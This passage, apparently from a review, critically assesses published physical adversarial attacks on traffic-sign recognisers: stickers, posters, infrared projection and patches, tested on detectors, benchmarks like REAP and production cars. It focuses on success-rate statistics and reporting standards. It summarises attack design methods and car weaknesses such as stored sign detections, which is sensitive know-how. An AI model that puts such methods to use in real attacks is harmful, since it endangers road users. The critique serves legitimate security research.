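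Their main explanation is that Eykholt and colleagues had cropped the signs closely by hand and resized the crops to 32 by 32 pixels. A distant sign then fills the frame just as a near one does, which removes much of the variation the test was supposed to include. The box a detector draws rarely fits the sign exactly, so the pattern would have to work wherever it lay within the box.

The response by Lu and colleagues refuted the idea that these stickers would make a car's detector miss the sign, at least for the two detectors tested. It did not refute Eykholt and colleagues' result for classifiers, which they had not presented as an attack on detectors. The stickers were designed for other networks, so the test showed that they did not transfer to these detectors, but not that a detector could resist stickers designed for it. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical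 pattern that could fool a detector. They thought a pattern that fooled one occasionally, under the right circumstances, was more likely to exist than one that did so consistently, but would be much less of a nuisance.

The cropping objection was partly right. When Eykholt and colleagues also tried looser crops, the stickers' targeted success on the American-sign classifier averaged 70% instead of 100%, although the classifier still gave some wrong answer in 90% of cases.

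Within months, the same group designed stickers to fool a detector. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) reported that YOLO missed the altered sign in almost all frames of a video and detected it only from about 3 to 4 feet away. In their full paper on detectors, Eykholt and colleagues reported lower miss rates for outdoor recordings.

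| Attack and detector | Frames fooled indoors | Frames fooled outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| Poster designed for YOLO v2, Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

These results met the challenge that Lu and colleagues had set, because a physical pattern now fooled a detector in most outdoor frames. They did not establish that a car would miss the sign, since the tests reached only 30 feet (9 metres) and Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles to future work. Under a majority vote across frames, the attacks on YOLO v2 would succeed outdoors, while the one on Faster R-CNN would fail.

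The averages also leave out where the detections occurred. If a camera approached the sign steadily from 30 feet away and YOLO detected it only within the last 4 feet, the attack would score about 87%, close to the indoor rates. An outdoor rate of 63.5% would mean that YOLO also detected the sign from farther away in some frames. The earlier those frames came, the more time a car would have had to react.

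### Neighbouring frames are not separate trials

A success rate based on hundreds of frames from one drive is less precise than it appears, because the frames are so similar. They show the same stickers on the same sign, in the same light, through the same camera. Between two neighbouring frames of the invented drive, the sign grows by about 2% in the image at 30 metres and by 7% at 10 metres. If the recogniser misses the sign in one frame, it will usually miss it in the next, so the second result adds little information.

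Statisticians have a standard formula for data that come in groups like this. For drives with m frames each,

effective number of frames = total frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same drive. Take ten drives of 45 frames. If the frames were independent, ρ would be 0 and all 450 would count. If ρ were 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 20 independent frames. If every frame of a drive always had the same result, ρ would be 1, and the 450 frames would be worth exactly ten.

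Correlation between frames also limits how much a majority vote can change the success rate. Suppose an attack works in 60% of frames. If the frames are independent, the attack succeeds in a majority of 5 frames 68% of the time and in a majority of 45 frames about 91% of the time. If all the frames of a drive succeed or fail together, the attack succeeds in 60% of drives, however many frames are counted.

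A success rate of 50% over all frames can describe two very different attacks. The recogniser might miss the sign in half the frames of every drive, or in every frame of half the drives and none of the rest. A car that needs only a few good frames would find the sign on every drive in the first case, provided those frames came early enough. In the second case, it would never find the sign on half the drives. Telling the two apart requires results for individual drives, because averages by distance could show 50% in every bin in both cases.

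Few early papers gave such results. Eykholt and colleagues based their drive-by rates on two consecutive recordings. A rate of 84.8% requires at least 33 sampled frames (28 successes out of 33), but it describes only two drives. Sampling every tenth frame reduces the correlation between frames, but it does not show how the attack would perform with weather, lighting or cameras that the researchers did not test.

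Zhao and colleagues drove past altered signs at two speeds and reported one rate for each combination of attack, speed and road.

| Attack | Road | 6 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Straight | 75% | 72% |
| Hiding | Crossroad, turning left | 64% | 60% |
| Appearing | Straight | 63% | 76% |
| Appearing | Crossroad, turning left | 81% | 78% |

On the straight road, the appearing attack did 13 percentage points better at the higher speed, although faster driving should blur the image more. The difference might be an effect of speed or ordinary variation between drives. At 30 frames per second, the slower approach yields about 450 frames and the faster one about 90, but distinguishing between these explanations requires repeated drives at each speed rather than more frames.

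### What "up to 100%" means for the infrared attack

In recent work, Zimmer and colleagues shine an infrared lamp through a printed film to project a pattern onto a sign. They describe success rates of up to 100% across various lighting conditions, distances and angles, "and in a moving vehicle (up to 30 km/h)", but the 100% does not come from the moving vehicle. Their physical tests also measure success in two different units.

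The stationary tests used ten patterns for each type of attack. For misclassification, the camera was 4 metres in front of the sign and 2 metres to its side. All ten patterns worked indoors. Outdoors, nine out of ten made the classifier read a speed limit as the lowest one, and eight made it read a speed limit as the highest. The patterns meant to turn STOP into a speed limit, and those that only had to cause some misreading, all worked outdoors. For hiding, the camera was moved back to 7 metres because the detector had trouble with signs at close range, and all ten patterns worked.

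The 100% is therefore the share of patterns that worked from a given position. Even if the ten patterns are a fair sample, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69% at the 95% confidence level. The share also varied with camera position. In indoor tests, the share of patterns that caused a speed limit sign to be recognised as the highest limit fell to 50% at one position.

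For the moving tests, Zimmer and colleagues attached the camera to a car's rear-view mirror and drove past the sign outdoors, starting 30 metres away. They drove at 10 and 30 kilometres per hour, avoiding higher speeds for safety. They took a simple average of success over all the cropped frames.

| Intended effect | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as the lowest limit | 99.4% | 98.0% |
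| Speed limit read as the highest limit | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| STOP read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| No sign detected | 79.8% | 85.7% |

These are high rates for a moving car, and they are a better guide to driving than the stationary results. But they are shares of frames, so the difference between 99.4% here and 90% in the stationary outdoor test does not show that movement helps the attack. The rates within the table are also hard to compare with each other. Causing any misreading is easier than causing a particular one, but at 10 kilometres per hour the untargeted attack had a lower rate than all three targeted attacks, possibly because the attacks used different signs and patterns.

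Each rate appears to come from a small number of drives. Zimmer and colleagues describe one video of 163 frames in which the attack failed in a single frame, which matches the 99.4% in the table. If the frames were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 96.6% to almost 100%. But the frames all come from one approach, so the interval does not measure how much a second approach might differ. Driving 30 metres at 10 kilometres per hour takes 10.8 seconds, so the camera recorded about 15 frames per second. At 30 kilometres per hour, it would record about 54 frames over the same distance, and a rate of 98.0% would again correspond to roughly one failed frame.

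Zimmer and colleagues also use the 163-frame video to argue that their attack would evade defences that look for labels changing from frame to frame. The attack failed in only one of those frames, so such a defence would have little to detect. The argument is weaker for the other attacks. At 10 kilometres per hour, the detector still found the supposedly hidden sign in about one frame in five. At 30 kilometres per hour, the classifier failed to read the STOP sign as the chosen speed limit in about eight of an estimated 54 frames. The average doesn't show whether those eight frames were scattered, which would make the label keep flickering, or consecutive, which would give the car about half a second without the false reading.

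## Do digital and small-scale tests predict success on the road?

Repeated drives past real signs are slow and expensive, so researchers often use cheaper tests. They digitally add the attack pattern to existing images, or they print a few patterns and photograph them at close range. Both kinds of test can give a success rate very different from the same attack's rate on the road.

### What a digital test leaves out

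In the simplest digital test, a researcher changes the pixels of an image file and passes the file to the recogniser. On the road, the pattern must first be printed, lit by whatever light falls on the sign, and captured by a camera.

Each step between the digital design and the camera's image changes the pattern. Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, so *The Outline of Deception* keeps its stickers' colour values between 32 and 223 on a scale of 0 to 255. Shade and evening light darken the pattern and reduce its contrast. An oblique viewing angle distorts its shape. The camera adds blur and noise, and its software may sharpen and compress the image.

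Distance matters because it determines how many pixels the sign occupies:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance

In the image from a hypothetical car camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a STOP sign 915 millimetres (36 inches) wide is 137 pixels wide at 10 metres but only 34 at 40 metres. A sticker 25 centimetres wide shrinks from 38 pixels to about 9, so most of the detail in its pattern disappears.

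Attack designers try to prepare for such changes with a method called expectation over transformation, in which software tests each draft of the pattern under random changes and adjusts it to work well on average. *The Outline of Deception* uses four random versions at each step, rotated by up to 15 degrees, rescaled by up to 10%, and with brightness altered by up to 20% and contrast by up to 10%. These changes can approximate the effects of a tilted camera or a cloud, but not the loss of detail at 40 metres.

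### How REAP makes digital tests more realistic

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that combines the scale of a digital test with more realistic images. It contains 14,651 real signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. Only the patch, the attack pattern on the sign, is artificial, and software fits it to each sign separately.

To place the patch, the software traces the sign's outline and finds four reference points on it, such as corners. It calculates the perspective change that turns a front view of the sign into the view in the photograph, then applies the same change to the patch. A triangle has only three corners, so the software uses a simpler transformation without perspective for triangular signs. Hingun and colleagues checked all the reference points by hand.

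The software then adjusts the patch to the light in the photograph:

rendered value = α × patch value + β

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). β is the 20th percentile of the real sign's pixel values, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If a sign at dusk has a 20th percentile of 0.15 and an 80th percentile of 0.55, α is 0.40. The black parts of the patch become 0.15 and the white parts 0.55, so the patch keeps only 40% of its original contrast.

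To check their rendering method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch. They then rendered the patch onto each clean photograph and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch. The typical error in pixel values was 0.11. They checked the patch's position and appearance, but not whether a detector would respond the same way to the real and rendered patches.

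Like Eykholt and colleagues, Hingun and colleagues leave out signs that the recogniser gets wrong even without an attack. Their success rate is the share of the remaining signs that the detector misses or mislabels with the patch, so it combines hiding with untargeted misclassification. They also report the false negative rate, the share of all signs that the detector misses or mislabels, with or without a patch.

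The attacker in these tests has full access to the detector but must use one patch for all signs of a class. Hingun and colleagues consider a shared patch more realistic than a separate one for each photograph, because an attacker could distribute the same sticker widely. They tested three detectors and three patch sizes: 10 by 10 inches (25 centimetres square), 10 by 20 inches, and two patches of 10 by 20 inches. These cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of a 36-inch STOP sign.

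### What REAP found

In the main version of the benchmark, which distinguishes 100 sign types, the smallest patch raised the false negative rate by 11 to 18 percentage points. For Faster R-CNN, the rate rose from 4.3% to 15.4%. The largest patch raised the rate to 50.0% for Faster R-CNN and to 62.8% and 72.8% for the other two detectors.

A simpler version, REAP-S, groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. Hingun and colleagues compared it with a type of test common in earlier work, which places a computer drawing of a sign at random on a background photograph. They set the detection thresholds so that each detector missed about the same share of clean signs in both tests. The table gives the attack success rates.

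| Patch | Signs | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 in | Drawn | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| 10 × 10 in | Real (REAP-S) | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 in | Drawn | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| 10 × 20 in | Real (REAP-S) | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 in | Drawn | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 in | Real (REAP-S) | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks are less effective than researchers had believed. That holds for the smallest patch, but the largest defeats each detector on more than four in five signs. This agrees with earlier physical tests by Eykholt and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, who used patches of about that size. Hingun and colleagues also understate the effect of the smallest patch on REAP-S. They write that it raises the false negative rate by 8 to 12 points, but their own results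 show a rise of 23 to 32.

The averages hide large differences between classes. These are some of the results for the smallest patch on Faster R-CNN.

| Sign class | Assumed width | Success on drawn signs | Success on real signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 600 mm | 100.0% | 80.1% |
| Circle | 750 mm | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| Octagon | 915 mm | 97.5% | 27.7% |
| Large rectangle | 915 mm | 84.8% | 10.2% |
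| Medium rectangle | 762 mm | 50.8% | 34.0% |
| Upside-down triangle | 1,220 mm | 16.4% | 3.8% |

Every class counts equally in the average of 39.2%, although more than half of the signs are circles. If every sign counted equally, the average would be roughly 32%.

Hingun and colleagues also conclude that success on drawn signs does not predict success on real ones, or even which classes are easiest to attack. The two rectangles fit this claim, because the large one is easier to attack in the drawn test and the medium one is easier in the realistic test. But across all the classes they report, the order from easiest to hardest to attack is fairly similar in both tests. The rank correlation is about 0.85 for both Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

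The drawn test fails more clearly at predicting how high the rate will be. On YOLOF, seven of the 11 classes score 100% on drawn signs but between 25% and 89% on real signs. A digital rate near 100% is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in realistic images, though a very low one probably means the attack is weak.

Lighting explains part of the gap. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Each increase is somewhat less than half of the difference between drawn and real signs for that detector. Changing how they placed the patch in perspective had a smaller effect.

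An unrealistic test can also make a defence look worse than it is. Hingun and colleagues trained detectors on images that already contained attack patches, a defence called adversarial training. Against the smallest patch on drawn signs, the defended YOLOF seemed as vulnerable as the undefended Faster R-CNN, with rates of 73.4% and 73.1%, but on real signs the rates were 12.7% and 39.2%. The defended DINO missed fewer signs with the patch than without it, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the patches used in training. They call for more research before anyone relies on these defences.

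### What REAP cannot test

Each REAP photograph shows a sign at a single moment. The benchmark therefore cannot test whether a patch would work throughout a car's approach to the sign, or how the car would combine correct and incorrect classifications from different frames.

The distances are also unknown, because the photographs lack the camera details needed to calculate them. Hingun and colleagues had to assume a standard American size for each class, although the signs come from many countries and STOP signs in the United States alone can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide. If a sign is actually 24 inches wide, a patch that REAP treats as 10 inches wide would be less than 7 inches wide.

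REAP adds the patch to a photograph that the camera has already taken and processed, so the patch does not go through the printer, the lens or the camera's software. Its lighting adjustment is uniform across the patch, so it cannot reproduce a shadow across half the sign or glare on one corner. Driving simulators can vary such conditions freely, but their scenes are less realistic.

### Reliance on a few standard classifiers

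Even a test with realistic images can overstate success on the road if the recogniser is unusually easy to fool. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, note that even new attack papers usually test on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the classifiers for American and German signs that Eykholt and colleagues used. Each classifier is normally used only with its own dataset, so a difference in attack success between the two could come from the network or the training images.

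Pavlitska and colleagues separated the two by training eight networks on both datasets. Three were standard choices for traffic signs: the small network behind LISA-CNN, the large one behind GTSRB-CNN, and CNN-STN, which has a component that can straighten the image. The other five were general-purpose image classifiers. For each network, they designed an inconspicuous attack in white, grey and black, and a more visible one with fewer restrictions.

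In the digital tests, the standard networks were generally easier to fool. The inconspicuous attack made the three standard networks read an American STOP sign as a 45 mph speed limit with 80% to 95% confidence. Three general-purpose networks, ResNet18, DenseNet and EfficientNet, made the same mistake with 31%, 35% and 47% confidence. A recogniser that rejects low-confidence readings might have discarded the readings from these general-purpose networks.

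Pavlitska and colleagues ran an indoor test they call a "drive-through", in which they moved a camera from far away towards printed STOP signs pinned to a white wall. They tested only the three standard networks and calculated the share of attempts in which the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer.

| Network | Training signs | Inconspicuous attack | Visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (LISA-CNN) | American | 100.0% | 100.0% |
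| Large | American | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| CNN-STN | American | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Small | German | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| Large (GTSRB-CNN) | German | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | German | 0.0% | 100.0% |

A paper that tested only LISA-CNN trained on American signs would have reported complete success, but the same network trained on German signs almost always resisted the inconspicuous attack. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability of the American versions to the smaller dataset, which has 6,834 images, compared with 51,839 in the German one. But they designed a new pattern for every network and dataset, so some of the difference may come from the quality of the patterns.

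The CNN-STN results show how poorly a digital result can predict a physical one. Digitally, the visible attack fooled both the American and German versions with more than 99% confidence. On camera, it always fooled the German version but never the American one. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that some of the printed changes were too faint for the camera, but say that this does not fully explain the difference.

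The results from Pavlitska and colleagues are good evidence against relying on one standard classifier. They are weaker evidence that general-purpose networks would resist attacks on the road, because the team tested those networks only digitally. All the recognisers were classifiers, so the tests don't show whether a detector would have found the sign.

### How far away is half a metre?

*The Outline of Deception* (December 2025) reports a physical test of stickers that follow the edge of a sign and leave its central symbol uncovered. The researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. They cropped the photographs and passed them to four classifiers, all of which had correctly classified prints of the unaltered signs.

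The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases on GTSRB-CNN, the network the researchers had designed the stickers for, and in 43.3% to 51.7% on the other three. For this test, they chose stickers from the network whose patterns had transferred best in digital tests, so the rates probably overstate what an average sticker would achieve.

The distances sound short, but an A4 print is also much smaller than a road sign. A small sign nearby and a large one farther away take up the same part of a camera's view if the ratio of width to distance is the same:

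equivalent distance = photograph's distance × width of real sign ÷ width of print

If the printed sign fills the 210-millimetre width of an A4 sheet, the test distances correspond to the following distances from a real sign.

| Distance from the print | 600 mm sign | 750 mm sign | 915 mm sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.4 m | 1.8 m | 2.2 m |
| 1 m | 2.9 m | 3.6 m | 4.4 m |
| 1.5 m | 4.3 m | 5.4 m | 6.5 m |

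Half a metre is therefore equivalent to about 2 metres from a full-size sign. The farthest photographs correspond to at most 6.5 metres, which a car at 30 miles per hour covers in half a second, whereas the car in the earlier braking example needed about 15 metres to stop. To imitate a 915-millimetre sign 30 metres away, the researchers would have had to photograph the print from about 6.9 metres. Margins around the printed sign would make the sign itself smaller and so increase the equivalent distances somewhat.

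The conversion accounts only for the sign's apparent size, but a phone camera can also record much more detail than a car's camera from the same position. The study's photographs were 3,072 pixels wide. If they covered a view about 60 degrees wide, the print would span roughly 370 pixels even at 1.5 metres. The classifiers used images only 128 pixels wide, so every photograph would have had more detail than they used. With the hypothetical car camera, which has a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a 915-millimetre sign would span fewer than 128 pixels beyond about 11 metres.

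The success rate still fell as the phone moved away. *The Outline of Deception* partly attributes this to the small prints and the poorer image quality at a distance. If the estimate of 370 pixels is about right, a shortage of pixels is unlikely to fully explain the drop, and success might fall further at the distances where a car needs to recognise a sign.

### Sixteen readings from four photographs

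*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) tests a defence. During training, the method links images of signs to written descriptions, such as "Octagonal red sign; mandatory stop." The finished classifier works without the text, and its training includes no attacked images.

The physical test used a real Speed Limit 35 sign with two printed paper bars attached, covering about 19% of its surface. Four types of classifier read four photographs of the sign, taken from 76, 203, 292 and 458 centimetres, once with ordinary training and once with the defence. The ordinary classifiers were right in 6 of 16 cases (37.5%) and the defended ones in 12 of 16 (75%).

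These are counts of correct readings, so an untargeted attack success rate would be 10 of 16 (62.5%) without the defence and 4 of 16 (25%) with it. Attributing these rates to the stickers would also require readings of the clean sign from the same positions.

If all 16 readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for correct readings would run from 15% to 65% without the defence and from 48% to 93% with it. The intervals overlap, but because both sets of classifiers were tested on the same photographs, it is fairer to compare the cases in which they disagreed. If the defence corrected six errors and introduced none, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it corrected seven and introduced one, chance would do so about 7% of the time.

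The readings are not independent, however, because all four classifiers used the same four photographs. Glare obscuring part of the sign in one photograph, for example, could affect all four readings of it. With a correlation of 0.5 between readings of the same photograph, the 16 readings would count as about six independent ones under the formula for grouped results. The test also used only one sign, so it cannot show how the defence would perform on others.

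In digital tests with the same type of sticker on American signs, the defence improved accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the classifier. The improvement in physical tests was 37.5 points. The defence might work better on real photographs, but with so few readings, much of the difference could be due to chance.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues designed their attacks using GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN and then tried them on other classifiers, so the test measures resistance to transferred stickers. They leave stickers designed for the defended classifier itself to future work.

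### What a paper needs to report

Hingun and colleagues point out that physical tests differ in viewing angle, lighting, distance and sometimes even printer, which makes their results hard to compare. Readers can judge whether two success rates are comparable only if both papers report these conditions:

- the real width of the sign or print, the size of the patch, and the share of the sign it covers
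- the distances and viewing angles, with the sign's width in pixels at each distance
- the camera, its resolution and focal length, and any cropping or resizing before recognition
- the printer and material, the weather or indoor lighting, and the time of day
- the recogniser, its training data and its detection threshold, and the model on which the researchers designed the attack
- results under the same conditions for the clean sign and for an unoptimised patch of the same size
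- how many patterns the researchers designed, how many they tested physically, and how they chose them
- the definition of success and the rule for combining frames, with the numbers of signs, separate drives and images behind each rate

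## What do tests on production cars measure?

A production car may process hundreds of images as it approaches a sign, but the driver sees only an icon on the dashboard. A test on such a car therefore measures the combined effect of the camera, the recogniser and the rules that decide when the icon appears. The test cannot separate their effects, because the carmaker does not disclose the results for individual frames.

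### When the icon appears

Wang and colleagues tested four car models, three of which recognise speed limits. Those three displayed a new limit only when the car's body was halfway past the sign, even though the camera had detected it earlier. This timing makes sense, because a limit applies from the sign onwards, and a driver who saw a higher limit in advance might speed up too soon. Drivers must react to a STOP sign before they reach it, and one model kept the STOP icon lit from the first detection until the car had passed the sign.

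Wang and colleagues check the car's display for a speed limit as the car passes the sign, and for a STOP sign at any time before the car passes it, because the driver needs the two signs at different moments. The attack succeeds if the display does not show the correct sign.

The display can also differ from what the recogniser read. *MobilBye* (2019) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit that owners can add to an existing car, by projecting speed limit signs with unusual numbers. The unit displayed 60 for a projected 69, 80 for 88, and 110 for both 180 and 190, which suggests that it displays only limits from a fixed list. It displayed nothing for 15 of the 21 projected numbers, including 43, and a blank display doesn't show whether the unit failed to find the sign or found it and rejected the number.

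### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and list five models, four of which they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises only STOP signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, so there are five pairs of car and sign type.

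Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks, because these disable a car's sign recognition most directly. They chose the three published attacks that had worked physically on models other than the one each was designed for. These came from Eykholt and colleagues' paper on detectors, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues. None of these groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They checked the copies by measuring their success on the models that the original papers had attacked.

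| Attack | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| Jia and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The copies were about as strong as the originals or stronger, so poor copying is unlikely to explain failures on the cars. For the car tests, Wang and colleagues designed each of the three attacks separately on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. With five pairs of car and sign type, this makes 30 combinations.

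The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, in light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. Each run started about 50 metres from the sign, too far for any of the cars to detect a clean one. The car then drove past at 5 miles per hour, the speed limit on the roof. Every combination had three runs. Each pair also had three runs with a clean sign, and the cars displayed the sign correctly in all 15 of those runs.

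The table shows in how many runs each attack hid the sign. The speed limit column combines C2, C3 and C4.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Source model | STOP, C1 | STOP, C2 | Speed limit, three cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
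| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, both with STOP signs on C2. The attack with the highest transfer rate in its original paper failed in all 30 of its runs, while the one with the lowest rate produced one of the two successes. In this small sample, the published transfer rates did not predict which attack would work on a car.

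### Why 6.67% and 51.6% are hard to compare

Wang and colleagues compare their 6.67% with 51.6%, the average of the three transfer rates in the original papers, but the two figures measure different things. The 6.67% is the share of combinations in which a car failed to display the sign. One of the three transfer rates, the 89.8% for Jia and colleagues, equals the average of their hiding rates on four public detectors (95.02%, 95.40%, 71.02% and 97.64%), each of which is a share of frames.

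If a car needs to detect a sign only briefly to light the dashboard icon, an attack that hides the sign in half the frames could have a success rate of 50% measured by frames and 0% measured by the icon, even on the same recogniser. Both the target and the measure changed between the 51.6% and 6.67% results, so the drop does not show how much less effective the patterns are on production recognisers than on public ones.

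Wang and colleagues also conclude that C2's STOP sign recognition can be much more vulnerable than public models, because two attacks with transfer rates below 50% succeeded on C2 in every run. The conclusion is plausible for those two patterns, since hiding the sign for a whole approach is harder than hiding it in most frames. But the other four patterns never worked on C2, so the average success rate over all six is 33.3%. The evidence shows that C2 is vulnerable to particular patterns rather than to hiding attacks in general.

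They suggest that the weakness may exist because the manufacturer tuned the software to avoid false alarms or has been slow to adopt newer models. A high detection threshold would fit the first explanation, since it prevents false alarms but makes real signs easier to hide. Nobody outside the company can test these ideas without access to the software.

The study also covers a smaller share of cars than Wang and colleagues estimate. Their figure, at least 33.2% of the cars with TSR sold in the United States in 2023, includes the total sales of all five possible brands, even the one they did not test. Without that brand, the share would be between about 19% (if it was Toyota) and 30% (if it was Mazda). The estimate also assumes that every car a brand sold behaves like the one model tested.

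### How long a car remembers a sign

While looking for the cause of the failures, Wang and colleagues found that some of the cars store a detected sign's type and location until they pass the sign. The researchers call this design spatial memorization.

They tested for this memory with clean signs. They showed the stationary car a roadside sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the spot where it had been. If the car had remembered a STOP sign, the icon would stay lit during the wait and go out as the car passed the spot. If it had remembered a speed limit, the limit would appear as the car passed the spot.

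Wang and colleagues repeated every setting three times. The results were the same for both display times and all three waits.

| Car | Sign | Runs in which the car remembered the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | STOP | 0 of 18 |
| C2 | STOP | 18 of 18 |
| C2 | Speed limit | 18 of 18 |
| C3 | Speed limit | 18 of 18 |
| C4 | Speed limit | 18 of 18 |

The cars display a speed limit when the car's body is halfway past the sign. By then the sign is beside the car and no longer in front of the camera, so the software must have stored the detection. The experiment shows that the stored detection lasts at least a minute.

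Wang and colleagues waited no longer than 60 seconds, with the car standing still, so their test does not show that the memory lasts indefinitely, as they describe it. The results would have been the same if the memory expired on a timer that ran only while the car was moving. This makes little difference for most approaches to a sign, because a moving car passes the sign within a few seconds of detecting it.

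The memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. A hiding attack must prevent every detection long enough to be stored. An appearing attack needs only one such detection, after which the false sign stays in memory. Showing a clean sign for one second was enough for C2, C3 and C4 to store it, and the minimum may be shorter, since Wang and colleagues didn't test shorter times. They later based two new scores on this memory, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks.

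Ma and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their appearing attack. Outdoors at night, YOLO v5 detected the false STOP sign in 47.8% of frames, but they argue that a car's memory could raise success to 100% at the system level. They inferred the 100% figure from the frame results, not from what a dashboard displayed.

### Does memory explain the failed attacks?

Wang and colleagues say that memory "might be" one major factor in the low success rate. Their results show that it cannot be the whole cause. C1 did not remember the sign in any of the 18 memory runs, yet all six attacks on it failed. Both successful attacks were on C2, which remembered signs every time.

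Of the six altered STOP signs tested on both cars, two fooled C2 and none fooled C1. If memory were the only difference between the cars, C1 should have been easier to fool. Memory also cannot explain why only two of the signs fooled C2, because its memory was the same for all six. Something else must have affected the results, most likely how well each pattern worked on each car's recogniser.

C1 is a less clear counterexample for two reasons. The shortest wait in the memory experiment was 20 seconds, so C1 may still remember a sign for several seconds, as a tracker does. The definition of success can also have the same effect as a memory, because an attack on a STOP sign fails if the icon appears at any point before the car passes the sign. If C1 displayed the icon briefly at 30 metres and then lost the sign, that run could still count as a failed attack.

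The low speed probably also made it harder to hide the sign. The 50-metre approach takes about 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour, but less than four at 30 miles per hour. If one second of detection is enough for a car to store a sign in memory, the slower approach gives it many more chances to do so. An attack that occasionally fails for a second could therefore succeed on a road even if it failed on the roof. Faster driving also blurs the image, which could help or harm the attack, so tests at higher speeds are needed to show how much the success rate would change.

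Map data cannot have caused the failures, because the researchers had put up the signs temporarily on a roof and no map contained them. They also found no evidence on the manufacturers' websites or in the manuals that the tested brands combine the camera with other sources to recognize signs.

To tell whether an attack failed because of the car's memory or because the recogniser resisted it, researchers need to know at which distances the car detects the altered sign. They could use the memory to find out, by showing C2, C3 or C4 an altered sign at a fixed distance for one second, covering it, and driving past. If the car displayed the sign as it did in the memory experiment, the recogniser must have detected it from that distance. Repeating the test at several distances would give a detection rate for each one, without access to the software. Memory would be a good explanation for the failed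 attack if the car detected the sign at only one or two distances, but if it detected the sign at almost every distance, the attack would have failed even without memory.

### What three runs can establish

Every combination in the study either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes it impossible to calculate statistical significance for each combination, because many tests divide by the standard deviation, which is zero here. They add that data without variation are enough to confirm the hypothesis.

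That is true of a t-test, but an exact binomial interval does not need any variance. Suppose an attack has a true success rate p and the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all three runs, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. An attack that hides a sign on six out of ten approaches would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. By the same calculation, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

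| Runs | Highest rate if every run fails | Lowest rate if every run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 90.5% |

These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided interval, like the one given earlier for the infrared patterns, is wider. Its upper limit is 71% when an attack succeeds in none of three runs.

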